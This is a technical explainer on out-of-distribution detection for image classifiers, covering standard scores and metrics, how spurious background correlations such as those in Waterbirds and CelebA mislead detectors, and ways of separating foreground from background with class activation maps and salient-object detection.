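# Out-of-distribution detection for images by separating foreground from background

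## What the detector must decide, and how its success is measured

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that a machine-learning model has no good basis for making predictions about, so that the system can reject them or hand them to a person. For images, the model is usually a classifier, a neural network that assigns every picture to one class from a fixed list.

A classifier trained on photographs of cows, sheep and horses, nearly all in meadows, has no output for "none of these". Given a photograph of a deer in a meadow, it will pick one of the three animals, quite possibly with high confidence. A detector running alongside it computes one number for the picture, the OOD score, and if the score is high enough, the system treats the picture as unfamiliar. The deer is hard to detect because most of the pixels show grass, which is also common in the training set, and only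 the animal is new. One family of methods therefore separates the animal from the grass and treats the two differently. The right treatment depends on the detector's purpose, and people disagree about what that purpose is.

### Objects, surroundings and two kinds of change

An image is in-distribution (ID), or familiar, if it comes from the same kind of images and classes as the training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar, if it does not. Researchers nearly always use "out-of-distribution" more narrowly, for an image that shows no object of any training class, and "unfamiliar" on its own has that narrower meaning. Near-OOD images closely resemble the training images, as the deer does, while far-OOD images, such as a page of handwriting, plainly differ from them.

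The foreground is the part of the image that shows the object named by the class label, or the main object if no known class is present. Everything else is background. A mask marks each pixel or small square patch as foreground or background.

Images can differ from the training set in two ways. Semantic shift is a change in which kinds of object appear. Covariate shift is a change in appearance, such as a new background, different lighting or another camera, that leaves the correct label unchanged. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, illustrate both with dogs. If the training dogs sit on grass, a dog in a raincoat against a dark backdrop is a covariate shift, and a fox is a semantic shift however much it looks like a dog. Covariate shift changes $P(X)$ but not $P(Y \mid X)$, where $X$ is the image and $Y$ is the label. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution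 Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so an image can show either, both or neither.

Semantic shift corresponds only roughly to the foreground, and covariate shift only roughly to the background. A raincoat on a dog is a covariate shift in the foreground, and dusk darkens the dog as much as the field behind it. Even a perfect mask therefore isolates only some of the covariate shift, which limits methods that rely on masks.

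Crossing the object with its background gives four cases:

| | Usual background | Unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| **Known object** | Cow in a meadow: accept | Cow on a beach: depends on the user |
| **Unknown object** | Deer in a meadow: flag | Deer on a beach: flag |

The deer on the beach should be the easiest unfamiliar image to catch, since both the animal and the setting are new. The deer in the meadow is an example of spurious OOD, an unfamiliar image with a background typical of a known class, and a detector that uses the whole image may accept it because of the grass. The cow on the beach is harder for a different reason, because there is no agreement on whether the detector should accept it.

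### Whether to flag a cow on a beach

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a detector should accept known objects whose appearance has changed. They observe that earlier tests either left such images out or counted them as OOD, and that counting them as OOD contradicts the main aim of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training set. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering some forty methods, follows the same rule, so a detector should accept a blurry image of a dog if dogs are a known class.

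The formal definition of OOD does not fit that rule as well as one might expect. It calls a distribution OOD when the training distribution puts almost no probability in the region where the new one puts nearly all of its own. Read strictly, that would include images of cows on beaches if no cow in the training images stood on sand. These images count as in-distribution only because of a separate decision to judge them by their label.

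Safety engineers have reason to decide the other way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) starts from the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which developers have argued that a system is safe. The argument no longer holds outside those conditions. One of the paper's examples of covariate shift is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The model may still recognise a pedestrian in the dark, but if the developers only gathered evidence for daylight, nobody knows how often it will, so an alarm is useful even when the label is right.

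*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), describes semantic shift as the usual target but makes an exception for high-risk tasks such as medical image classification, where a model should predict only for samples that come exactly from the training distribution. The full-spectrum paper, which shares three authors with the survey, nevertheless includes a test on chest X-rays in which images from other hospitals count as familiar and the system has to read them reliably. Both positions are defensible. A hospital will want images from a second scanner accepted if it has checked its model on that scanner, but may prefer to send them to a radiologist if it has not.

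Before choosing a method, the user has to decide whether it should flag images like the beach cow. A method that discards the background cannot flag the cow, while one that treats a strange background as evidence of unfamiliarity may do so, which a full-spectrum test will count as an error. Moving the threshold does not turn one method into the other.

### Scores for the whole image

Most separation methods take an existing score designed for the whole image and change its input or add a term to it, so the standard scores are worth knowing in some detail.

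The network first turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $f(x)$, a long list of numbers that summarises the picture. Its last layer turns the features into logits, one raw number $\ell_k$ for each of the $K$ classes. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\ell_j}}$$

In every formula below, a higher score $S$ means a more unfamiliar image. Several of the original papers use the opposite sign.

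**Maximum softmax probability.** Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, which takes the probability of the winning class and treats a low value as a warning:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

The softmax probability is a poor measure of how sure a network ought to be, but it ranks images surprisingly well. A network trained on handwritten digits gave pure random noise an average softmax probability of 91%. Yet when a digit image was paired with a noise image, the digit got the higher probability in about nine out of ten pairs.

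**Energy.** Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the logits before softmax rescales them:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\ell_k}$$

Large logits give a low energy. Ordinary classifier training lowers the energy of the training images, so an unfamiliar image should tend to have higher energy.

Suppose the deer photograph produces the logits 4 for cow, 1 for sheep and 0 for horse. Their exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 58.32. The largest softmax probability is 54.60 / 58.32 = 0.936, so $S_{\text{MSP}}$ = 0.064. The energy is −ln 58.32 = −4.07. Subtracting 3 from every logit gives 1, −2 and −3. The ratios between the exponentials stay the same, so $S_{\text{MSP}}$ doesn't change, but the energy rises to −1.07 because it also depends on the overall level of the logits.

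Liu and colleagues show a real example of such a pair, with one photograph from the training distribution and a picture of a house number from outside it. The softmax confidences are almost identical, at 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, work with the features instead of the logits. They compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how widely features scatter around their class means. With the sign reversed to match the convention above, the score is

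$$S_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \min_c \, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is the squared distance to the nearest class centre, in units of the training data's spread. If the features have standard deviations of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, uncorrelated direction, a displacement of 1 adds 0.25 to the score in the first direction and 4 in the second. The assumption is that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape.

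**ViM.** Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine both sources. The features of training images lie mostly near a lower-dimensional subspace, and the part of a new feature vector that sticks out of it is the residual $r(x)$. ViM multiplies the residual's length by a constant $\alpha$, which matches its average size to that of the largest logit, and treats the result as the logit of an imaginary extra class. The softmax probability of that class is the score. It ranks images exactly as this simpler expression does:

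$$\alpha\,\lVert r(x)\rVert - \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\ell_k}$$

The ViM score is the energy plus a term for unusual features. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) still includes ViM among the scores it compares.

None of the four formulas distinguishes the object from its surroundings. A typical convolutional network averages its features over all image positions before the last layer, so the resulting vector mixes features of the deer and the grass.

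Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that neither high uncertainty nor a large distance in feature space is the same as being OOD. A cow half hidden behind a sheep could easily produce uncertain logits even though the model was trained on both animals. They add that methods combining features and logits, such as ViM, do not fix this mismatch. If they are right, removing the background will not fix it either. Doing so can stop the grass from affecting the score, but the score would still measure uncertainty or distance.

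### From a score to a verdict: the threshold, FPR95 and AUROC

The system flags an image when its score $S(x)$ is at least a threshold $\lambda$ and accepts it otherwise. Developers normally set $\lambda$ using familiar images held back from training, because they cannot know in advance what unfamiliar images will turn up. They usually choose $\lambda$ so that the system accepts 95% of the familiar images.

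FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. Suppose a test uses 20 familiar photographs and 10 unfamiliar ones. The detector accepts the 19 familiar photographs (95%) and 3 unfamiliar ones that score below the threshold, so FPR95 is 3/10, or 30%.

"FPR" stands for false positive rate, but it can refer to different quantities depending on which class a paper calls positive. In the definition used here, familiar images are positive, so a false positive is an unfamiliar image that the detector accepts as familiar. Zhang and colleagues call unfamiliar images positive. Taken literally, their version is the share of familiar images the detector flags as unfamiliar when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

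AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 50% means chance performance and 100% means perfect ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that it also stays the same whichever class is called positive.

The small test above has 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. The seven flagged unfamiliar photographs all outscore the 19 accepted familiar ones, which makes 133 pairs correct. The three missed unfamiliar photographs all score below the one flagged familiar image, which makes three pairs wrong. FPR95 doesn't determine how the other 64 pairs are ordered. If they are all wrong, AUROC is 66.5%, and if they are all correct, it is 98.5%. An FPR95 of 30% is compatible with anything in between.

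One measure can also improve on real data while the other gets worse, so a paper that reports only one can leave out an important result. When Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax score with energy on a set of texture images, FPR95 improved from 59.28% to 52.79%, but AUROC worsened from 88.50% to 85.22%. Averaged over their six test sets, both improved, FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% and AUROC by about one point.

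Plain accuracy would be a worse measure than either. If one image in a hundred is unfamiliar, a detector that accepts every image is 99% accurate. The same imbalance matters when using FPR95 to predict how a detector will perform in practice. In a set of 1,000 images, ten of them unfamiliar, a detector with an FPR95 of 30% would catch about seven of the unfamiliar images and raise roughly 50 false alarms.

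Zhang and colleagues tested all four scores on one classifier with 1,000 classes. Their AUROC figures, in per cent, are:

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 92.68 |

ViM is the best of the four on far-OOD images but does worse than the 2016 baseline on near-OOD ones. Mahalanobis distance is not far above chance on the near-OOD set. It looked much stronger in one of Lee and colleagues' own tests, which used ten familiar classes and house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The plain distance cut FPR95 from the softmax score's 67.53% to 45.49%, and two more steps, a small change to the input and a combination of several network layers, brought it down to 3.58%. For this classifier, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets into near and far by how badly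 detectors did on them, so the gap between the two columns is partly a result of that sorting. Even so, a separation method that improves on one of these scores may be starting from a weak base, so it matters which score it is compared with.

### Three uses for the background

Once a method has separated the object from its background, it can use the background in three ways. First, it can remove the background's contribution from the whole-image score. Yang and colleagues do something close to this in the full-spectrum paper, without a mask, by subtracting the log-probability of low-level style statistics from that of the high-level features. This isolates the object's contribution only if style and object are statistically independent. Second, it can score the background separately. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Disentangled Foreground and Background Features*, Ding and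 Pang (2024) train the network with one extra class for background and combine that class's output with an ordinary score for the object, on the assumption that the background carries evidence of its own. Third, it can train on the background, for example by removing the cow from a picture, keeping the meadow, and teaching the network to treat the remaining image as a stand-in for unfamiliar ones. Learning that grass alone does not make a cow will help with the deer only if the removal took out the whole animal and the leftover meadow has something in common with the unfamiliar pictures that arrive later.

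## How the background misleads a detector that reads the whole image

Separating out the background is worthwhile only if the background distorts the score. It can be expected to, because training adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the labels, and the classifier can use any feature that predicts them. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier for cows and penguins. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the penguins near snow, so the network learns to raise its cow logit wherever there is grass. The training set has no pictures of empty fields to correct this, because every picture shows one of the two animals. A deer on grass therefore gets a high cow logit too, which tends to lower both its energy and its softmax score, so it looks familiar.

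The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, a relationship between the label and some other feature that holds in the training set but may not hold elsewhere. Puli and colleagues call the other feature a nuisance, and it need not be the background. In chest X-rays, for example, pneumonia can correlate with the way a particular hospital takes its images.

### Waterbirds: choosing how often the background gives away the class

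Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much harm this does to detection. They model an image as

$$x = \tau(z_{\text{inv}}, z_e)$$

Here $z_{\text{inv}}$ is the invariant features, which determine the label wherever the picture was taken, such as a bird's beak and claws. The environmental features $z_e$ come from the setting, and $\tau$ is the process that turns both into pixels. For a bird classifier, a boat on water is spurious OOD because its $z_e$ is familiar but its $z_{\text{inv}}$ is not. In a non-spurious OOD image, such as a cat indoors, both are unfamiliar.

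Their main test uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Because the images are composites, the experimenter can choose how often each kind of bird gets its usual background:

$$r = P(\text{water} \mid \text{waterbird}) = P(\text{land} \mid \text{landbird})$$

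Ming and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for $r$. If the two classes are equally common and the classifier makes the best possible use of the background, it gives a lake with no bird on it a probability $r$ of being "waterbird", which is 50%, 70% or 90%. At $r = 0.5$, the background gives no information about the bird.

They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, four times at each setting and scored the test images by energy. The spurious OOD images were photographs of land and water from Places, a large collection of scenes. The non-spurious images came from two other scene collections, iSUN and LSUN, and from SVHN, which contains house numbers. Each cell below gives FPR95 and then AUROC, as percentages averaged over the four runs.

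| Unfamiliar images | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: land and water scenes | 59.89 / 88.54 | 74.22 / 80.98 | 74.39 / 79.81 |
| Non-spurious: iSUN | 19.69 / 91.88 | 43.22 / 91.81 | 57.40 / 82.45 |
| Non-spurious: LSUN | 22.60 / 90.80 | 43.30 / 90.09 | 52.68 / 84.56 |
| Non-spurious: SVHN | 15.32 / 95.71 | 25.53 / 95.60 | 43.89 / 93.27 |

The detector performs worst on the spurious images in every column. At $r = 0.7$ it accepts about three quarters of them as birds. This failure would be hard to notice from the classifier's accuracy on familiar images, which fell only from 96.93% at $r = 0.5$ to 94.67% at $r = 0.9$.

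The effect of $r$ on the spurious images is less clear than the paper's phrase "severely worsened" suggests. FPR95 rises by 14 points between the first two settings and then levels off, and the standard deviation across runs is 12 to 13 points throughout. Detection worsens more on the non-spurious images, where average FPR95 rises from 19.2% to 51.3%, so the gap between the two kinds of image shrinks as the correlation grows.

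The familiar images may be part of the explanation. In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) point out that a biased classifier also gives low confidence to known objects in rare settings, such as a waterbird on land. The FPR95 threshold has to accept 95% of familiar images, so if a tenth of them are birds on the wrong background, it has to accept at least half of those. Loosening the threshold that far lets in more unfamiliar images of every kind.

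The column for $r = 0.5$ is the most relevant to the deer in the meadow. If cows, sheep and horses all stand in meadows, grass does not help to tell them apart, just as water does not help at $r = 0.5$. The detector still accepted 60% of the spurious images, compared with 19% of the others. A familiar background can apparently lead the detector to accept an unfamiliar image even when that background does not help to tell the known classes apart.

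That did not happen in a simpler test by Ming and colleagues, which used handwritten zeros and ones on four coloured backgrounds. The spurious OOD images were other digits on the same colours. FPR95 on them rose from 5.40% when colour carried no information about the digit to 13.5% and then 30.45% as Ming and colleagues strengthened the correlation. This is much closer to what the simple mechanism predicts. The difference from Waterbirds could be because natural scenes are richer than flat colours, or because the Waterbirds network started from pretrained weights and the digit network did not.

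Two features of the spurious set for Waterbirds may also limit how far its results carry over. Its images are photographs of scenes, which may contain no prominent object, so many are probably closer to an empty meadow than to a meadow with a deer in it. The familiar images are composites while the unfamiliar ones are ordinary photographs, so a detector might pick up traces of the pasting, which would make the task easier than it should be.

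### Checking that the background is to blame

Because a high error rate on lakes and forests does not prove that the classifier relied on them, Ming and colleagues looked at which class it chose. It labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird". A classifier that did not use the background might choose one class more often, but it would do so at about the same rate on land and water, so the two percentages would add up to about 100. They add up to 174.6, which is strong evidence that the background determined the chosen class.

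The second experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The classifier was trained to distinguish grey hair from other hair on a set where 82.9% of the grey-haired people were men and 82.9% of the rest were women. Bald men served as spurious OOD images because they have the male features correlated with grey hair but no hair to classify. FPR95 on them was 71.28% and AUROC was 82.04%, whereas the average FPR95 on the three non-spurious sets was 13.94%. Reducing the correlation to 0.7 lowered the FPR95 for bald men only to 70.18%.

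The classifier called 86.5% of the bald men grey-haired. This is weaker evidence than the bird result, because there is no matching group of bald women for comparison. Bald men may also be older on average than other people in the set, and grey hair is more common with age. More importantly for methods that use masks, the misleading feature is part of the person, so removing the background would leave it in place.

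### Why a better score or "invariant" training did not fix it

Ming and colleagues compared energy with four other scores. On Waterbirds at $r = 0.7$, switching from softmax probability to Mahalanobis distance cut FPR95 from 47.53% to 0.80% on the non-spurious images, but only from 74.68% to 69.35% on the spurious ones. Testing only on non-spurious images would therefore have made the problem look nearly solved. A score based on Gram matrices, which record how strongly features occur together, did best on the spurious bird images at 58.25%, but on the bald men it was about as bad as softmax (81.21% against 83.70%).

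They also tried five domain generalisation methods, which train a classifier on several environments, such as land and water, so that it works in all of them. In theory, only the object's own features will be equally reliable everywhere. These methods gave FPR95 values between 70.79% and 73.83% on the spurious bird images, against 74.22% for ordinary training. With standard deviations of 11 to 15 points, the differences are little evidence that the methods help.

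The paper explains mathematically why this can fail. Suppose the background contributes two numbers to the features. In one environment their averages are $(2, 0)$ for the first class and $(-2, 0)$ for the second, and in the other environment they are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. Both numbers vary around their averages with a variance of 1. Neither number is useful in both environments, so a method that selects stable features should drop each of them. But along the direction $p = (1, 2)/\sqrt{5}$, the averages are $+0.89$ for the first class and $-0.89$ for the second in both environments. This mixture of background features is stable, so the training method doesn't rule it out.

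Ming and colleagues prove that such a direction always exists if there are no more environments than background features and the environments' averages are linearly independent. Let $\beta$ be the average along $p$ divided by the variance, here 0.89. For an image whose object gives no evidence either way, and two equally common classes, the classifier's probability for the first class is

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta\, p^\top z_e}}$$

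The formula no longer depends on the object. The classifier reaches 99% confidence once $p^\top z_e$ is about 2.57, a value that roughly one in twenty ordinary backgrounds of that class exceed in this example. If it used only the invariant features, its confidence on the same image would be 50%. The theorem shows that confidently misclassified images exist but not how common they are, which is why the experiments matter.

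### Two early responses: features from CLIP, and training against the background

In 2022 Ming worked with another group on a detector that needs no training on the familiar images. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions that places images and texts in one vector space. For each known class they write a short caption, "this is a photo of a" followed by the class name, and measure the cosine similarity $s_k$ between the image and that caption. With the sign reversed, their score is

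$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = 1 - \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a constant, set to 1 in most of their experiments. MCM is short for Maximum Concept Matching.

On the spurious OOD test for Waterbirds, MCM had an FPR95 of 5.87% and an AUROC of 98.36%. Mahalanobis distance on CLIP's image features did better, with 2.21% and 99.55%. Softmax probability after fine-tuning CLIP on the bird images did much worse, with 39.57% and 90.99%. The proposed explanation is that CLIP's features are robust to distribution shift, while fine-tuning exposes the model to the spurious correlation.

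Zohrabi and colleagues object that a zero-shot test, in which nothing is trained on correlated data, does not fully capture the problem. This objection is fair for MCM but less convincing for the Mahalanobis result, because that method computes its class means from the familiar images. In the paper's larger tests, "fine-tuning" for the softmax score meant training one linear layer on top of frozen CLIP features. If the same was true here, the features still contained the information needed to separate birds from empty scenes, but the last layer did not use it.

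Despite the bird result, Mahalanobis distance on CLIP features is not a good detector in general. When the familiar images came from ten ImageNet classes and the unfamiliar ones from twenty similar classes, as with dogs and wolves, its FPR95 was 78.32%, against 5.00% for MCM. Evidently, a detector can ignore the background and still fail to recognise a new animal. Backgrounds can also mislead CLIP itself. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, published in August 2026, reports that a pretrained CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder has an average accuracy of 90.8% on Waterbirds but only 44.9% on the worst combination of bird and background.

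In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (AAAI 2023), Zhang and Ranganath looked to training to explain the weaknesses of the two main kinds of score. Scores based on outputs, such as softmax probability and energy, fail because the logits depend on the background, and they get worse as the correlation between background and class gets stronger. In some of their tests, these scores performed at or below chance. Scores based on features, such as Mahalanobis distance, are steadier but often poor, because the features include background information whether or not it predicts the class.

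The extra features make unfamiliar images harder to detect. If familiar images form a Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. A deer that differs from a cow by three standard deviations in one dimension adds roughly 9 to that squared distance, which is well within the normal variation. With only ten dimensions, the standard deviation is about 4.5, so the same increase is easier to detect. Li and colleagues note that only a few feature dimensions help to detect unfamiliar images, and that it is usually impossible to identify those dimensions without training on examples of such images.

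For the output scores, Zhang and Ranganath borrow a remedy from Puli and colleagues. They give each training image the weight

$$w = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}$$

where $y$ is the label and $z$ the nuisance. Take 100 waterbirds and 100 landbirds with $r = 0.9$. A waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 90 common images and the 10 rare ones then count for 50 each, so the background no longer predicts the bird. Where nobody has recorded the backgrounds, the outer border of each picture can stand in for $z$, provided that the objects sit in the middle.

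Reweighting does not remove the background from the features, so the method adds a penalty for the feature scores. It estimates the mutual information between the background and the combination of features and label, which is zero only if the two are independent, and training reduces this estimate. If cows always stood on grass in the original data, removing information about grass from the features would also remove information about cows. The method therefore applies the penalty under the reweighted distribution, where background and label are already independent.

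For both kinds of score, they report substantially better detection on images with a familiar background and no loss on other unfamiliar images. They also warn that results on Waterbirds change with the random seed used to generate the composites. They computed the Mahalanobis distance from one layer, and it sometimes did worse than the output scores. The stronger version in the 2021 experiments combined all layers and needed extra unfamiliar images for validation.

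A more basic limit is that removing the background, though it takes away a misleading cue, does not make the network learn the details that distinguish a cow from a deer. Puli and colleagues prove that an image of the animal alone is an ideal representation for telling cows from penguins in any setting. The same proof shows that the number of legs is also an ideal representation. Deer have four legs, as cows do, so a detector that used only this feature would not flag a deer as unusual.

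Later work has tried training on synthetic outliers, which some groups also tested on Waterbirds, as well as methods that leave the network unchanged. One of the latter, from Zohrabi and colleagues in 2025, first classifies the training images using the mean feature vector of each class. Waterbirds misclassified as landbirds probably stand on land, so the method gives them a separate mean. It then reassigns images to the nearest mean once, and uses the distance to the closest mean as the OOD score. This may help because birds in rare settings are now closer to a mean, which allows a stricter 95% threshold. Across five datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, they report an average improvement of 4.7% in AUROC and 9.3% in FPR95 over the next best method.

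### Do newer models still rely on the background?

Waterbirds is several years old and ResNet-18 is small by current standards, but two studies from 2026 suggest that models still rely on the background. Both measure context reliance, which is how much a model's answer about an object depends on its surroundings. Neither measures OOD detection.

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, June 2026) tested five object detectors, networks that locate and name the objects in a picture. It used photographs with a single annotated object and replaced each background with another natural scene. The detectors missed 90% to 227% more objects, depending on the network, and made 31% to 44% fewer predictions in total. They also produced fewer false positives. As with the cow on the beach, a known object is more likely to go unnoticed without its usual surroundings.

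Zlotnikov and colleagues ranked backgrounds by how often they occur with each object and found that the networks performed best in the middle of the range, not with the most common backgrounds. They found the same pattern in unaltered photographs, so clumsy pasting is unlikely to be the whole cause.

The deer in the meadow corresponds to the opposite test, in which the usual surroundings are present but the object is missing. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes such a test for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The paper measured how often a model wrongly reported a target object in three kinds of pictures made without it. The unmodified model, apparently LLaVA-1.6-7B, did so in 61.2% of pictures with the object masked out, 64.8% of pictures where software had filled in the gap left by the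 object, and 56.0% of pictures that lacked the object but showed things that usually accompany it.

Those rates need a comparison because some models answer "yes" too often. The same paper tests LLaVA-1.6-7B on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects, using a version that picks the absent objects at random. The reported accuracy, recall and share of "yes" answers imply a false positive rate of about 20%. The comparison is rough because the pictures differ, but suggestive surroundings seem to make the error about three times as common. The paper does not claim to have found a single cause for the error.

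Further training that suppressed answers based on context while preserving correct ones lowered the three rates to between 12.3% and 22.5%. The gain could be smaller on other pictures, because the same three procedures produced both the test pictures and the training examples. The newer Qwen3.5-9B also had the problem seen in LLaVA. On a test that included pictures with and without an object, and with and without its usual context, the model's accuracy before this training was 59.8% overall and 47.5% on the worst of the four combinations.

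## Finding the foreground: ways to obtain a mask

A detector needs a mask showing which pixels are cow before it can treat the cow and the meadow differently. The usual training set from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has about 1.28 million images, so drawing the masks by hand would take more than 21,000 hours at a minute each. Those masks still wouldn't cover the photographs that arrive once the system is running. Most methods therefore get their masks from one of four automatic sources: the classifier itself, a network trained to find whatever catches the eye, a ready-made detector or segmenter, or CLIP. All four make mistakes, and mistakes on unknown kinds of objects matter most for OOD detection.

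### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that an ordinary classifier already contains a rough map of where its object is. The averaging and weighting at the end of a typical convolutional network are both linear, so applying a class's weights at every position first and averaging afterwards gives the same logit. The values before averaging form the class activation map, or CAM:

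$$M_c(i,j) = w_c^\top f_{ij}$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the feature vector at row $i$ and column $j$, and $w_c$ holds the weights of class $c$. To get a mask, a program rescales the map to between 0 and 1 and marks every position at or above a threshold as foreground. Ding and Pang do this with the map of the labelled class and a threshold of 0.5.

CAM needs no supervision beyond the class labels, and computing the map takes one pass through the network. The map is coarse, with 14 × 14 positions in Zhou and colleagues' best network. Grad-CAM, a later variant, replaces the class weights with the average gradient of the class's logit with respect to each feature map, so it also works on networks that do not end in global average pooling and a linear layer.

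Suppose a cow photograph gives a 3 × 3 grid with two features per square, one that responds to heads and one that responds to hide, and that the cow class has weights 2 and 1. The head is in the top right square, where the features are (4, 2), so the map has the value 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10 there. The body fills the middle row, with features (0, 4), (1, 4) and (1, 2), which give 4, 6 and 4. The other squares are grass and have low values. Dividing by the maximum gives the map on the right:

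$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 10 \\ 4 & 6 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 & 1 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

At a threshold of 0.5, the mask contains two of the cow's four squares, the head and the middle of the body. At 0.2, the value Zhou and colleagues used to draw boxes around objects, it contains all four.

The map typically covers only part of the object, such as half a cow, because it shows what the classifier used to recognise the class and not where the object ends. Zhou and colleagues' examples highlight the heads of hens and briard dogs, and the plates of a barbell. Their best network chose the wrong class for 35.0% of test images, and either the wrong class or a wrong box for 56.4%. So even when it recognised the object, it misplaced the box about a third of the time, and a box is easier to get right than a pixel mask. A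 better classifier doesn't necessarily help, since the original version of the same network classified more accurately but had a coarser 7 × 7 map and located objects less well.

CAM can also include too much. Ding and Pang show a classifier that focuses on the rider when it should recognise the horse, because many horses in the training set have riders. A mask made from that map would put the rider in the foreground and could leave out part of the horse.

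### Why rescaling finds a foreground in an empty field

Now suppose the photograph shows only grass. The cow map has low values everywhere, but dividing by the maximum removes that information:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 & 0.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.25 & 0.5 \\ 0.75 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

At a threshold of 0.5, six of the nine squares count as foreground, three times as many as in the photograph with a cow. Scaling sets the largest value in any map with a positive maximum to 1, so at least one position always passes the threshold. The cow's logit, the average of the unscaled map, was 3 in the first picture and is 0.2 here, but the mask doesn't reflect this difference.

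An absolute threshold avoids this. *Image Background Serves as Good Proxy for Out-of-distribution Data* (Pei, 2023) applies the whole classifier, including the softmax, at every position of a training image. Positions where the labelled class gets a probability of at least 95% count as familiar, those where it gets less than 5% count as unfamiliar, and the rest are not used to train the OOD output. A square with logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cow, sheep and horse has a cow probability of 93.6%, so it is not used. With this threshold, an image can have no foreground at all. But a classifier that has learned to associate grass with cows may still give a square of grass a cow probability of 95%.

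Another remedy is to check first whether the image contains an object. *RADIOlogy* (2026), a method for finding anomalies without training, makes its masks from colour alone. It takes the median colour along the image border, measures each pixel's distance from that colour, and splits the distances into two groups with Otsu's method, a standard way to choose the threshold that makes each group as uniform as possible. A patch is foreground if any of its pixels is in the far group. Otsu's method will also split an image of bare carpet, which has no object, so a separate check compares the image with words such as "object" and "thing" and with words for surfaces. The border colour is a sensible guide to the background when a product lies on a plain table, but in a meadow the method might separate sunlit grass from shade.

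### Salient-object detection

A salient-object detector is a network that outlines whatever is most likely to attract a person's attention. Early versions combined contrasts in colour, brightness and orientation (Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, 2025, *Towards Open World Detection*). Current ones learn from hand-drawn outlines, often about 10,000 of them. A user can download a trained network and run it without training it further. Because it needs only the image and not the class name, it may well find the deer.

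The weakness of salient object detection comes from the photographs used for training. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Salient Objects in Clutter*, found that most datasets for this task leave out images with no salient object, and that the images they include tend to show one or a few objects against a simple background. A network trained on them has few examples from which to learn that the correct mask can be empty. Their dataset, SOC, has 3,000 images with salient objects and 3,000 without, including 783 textures as well as skies, crowds and shops.

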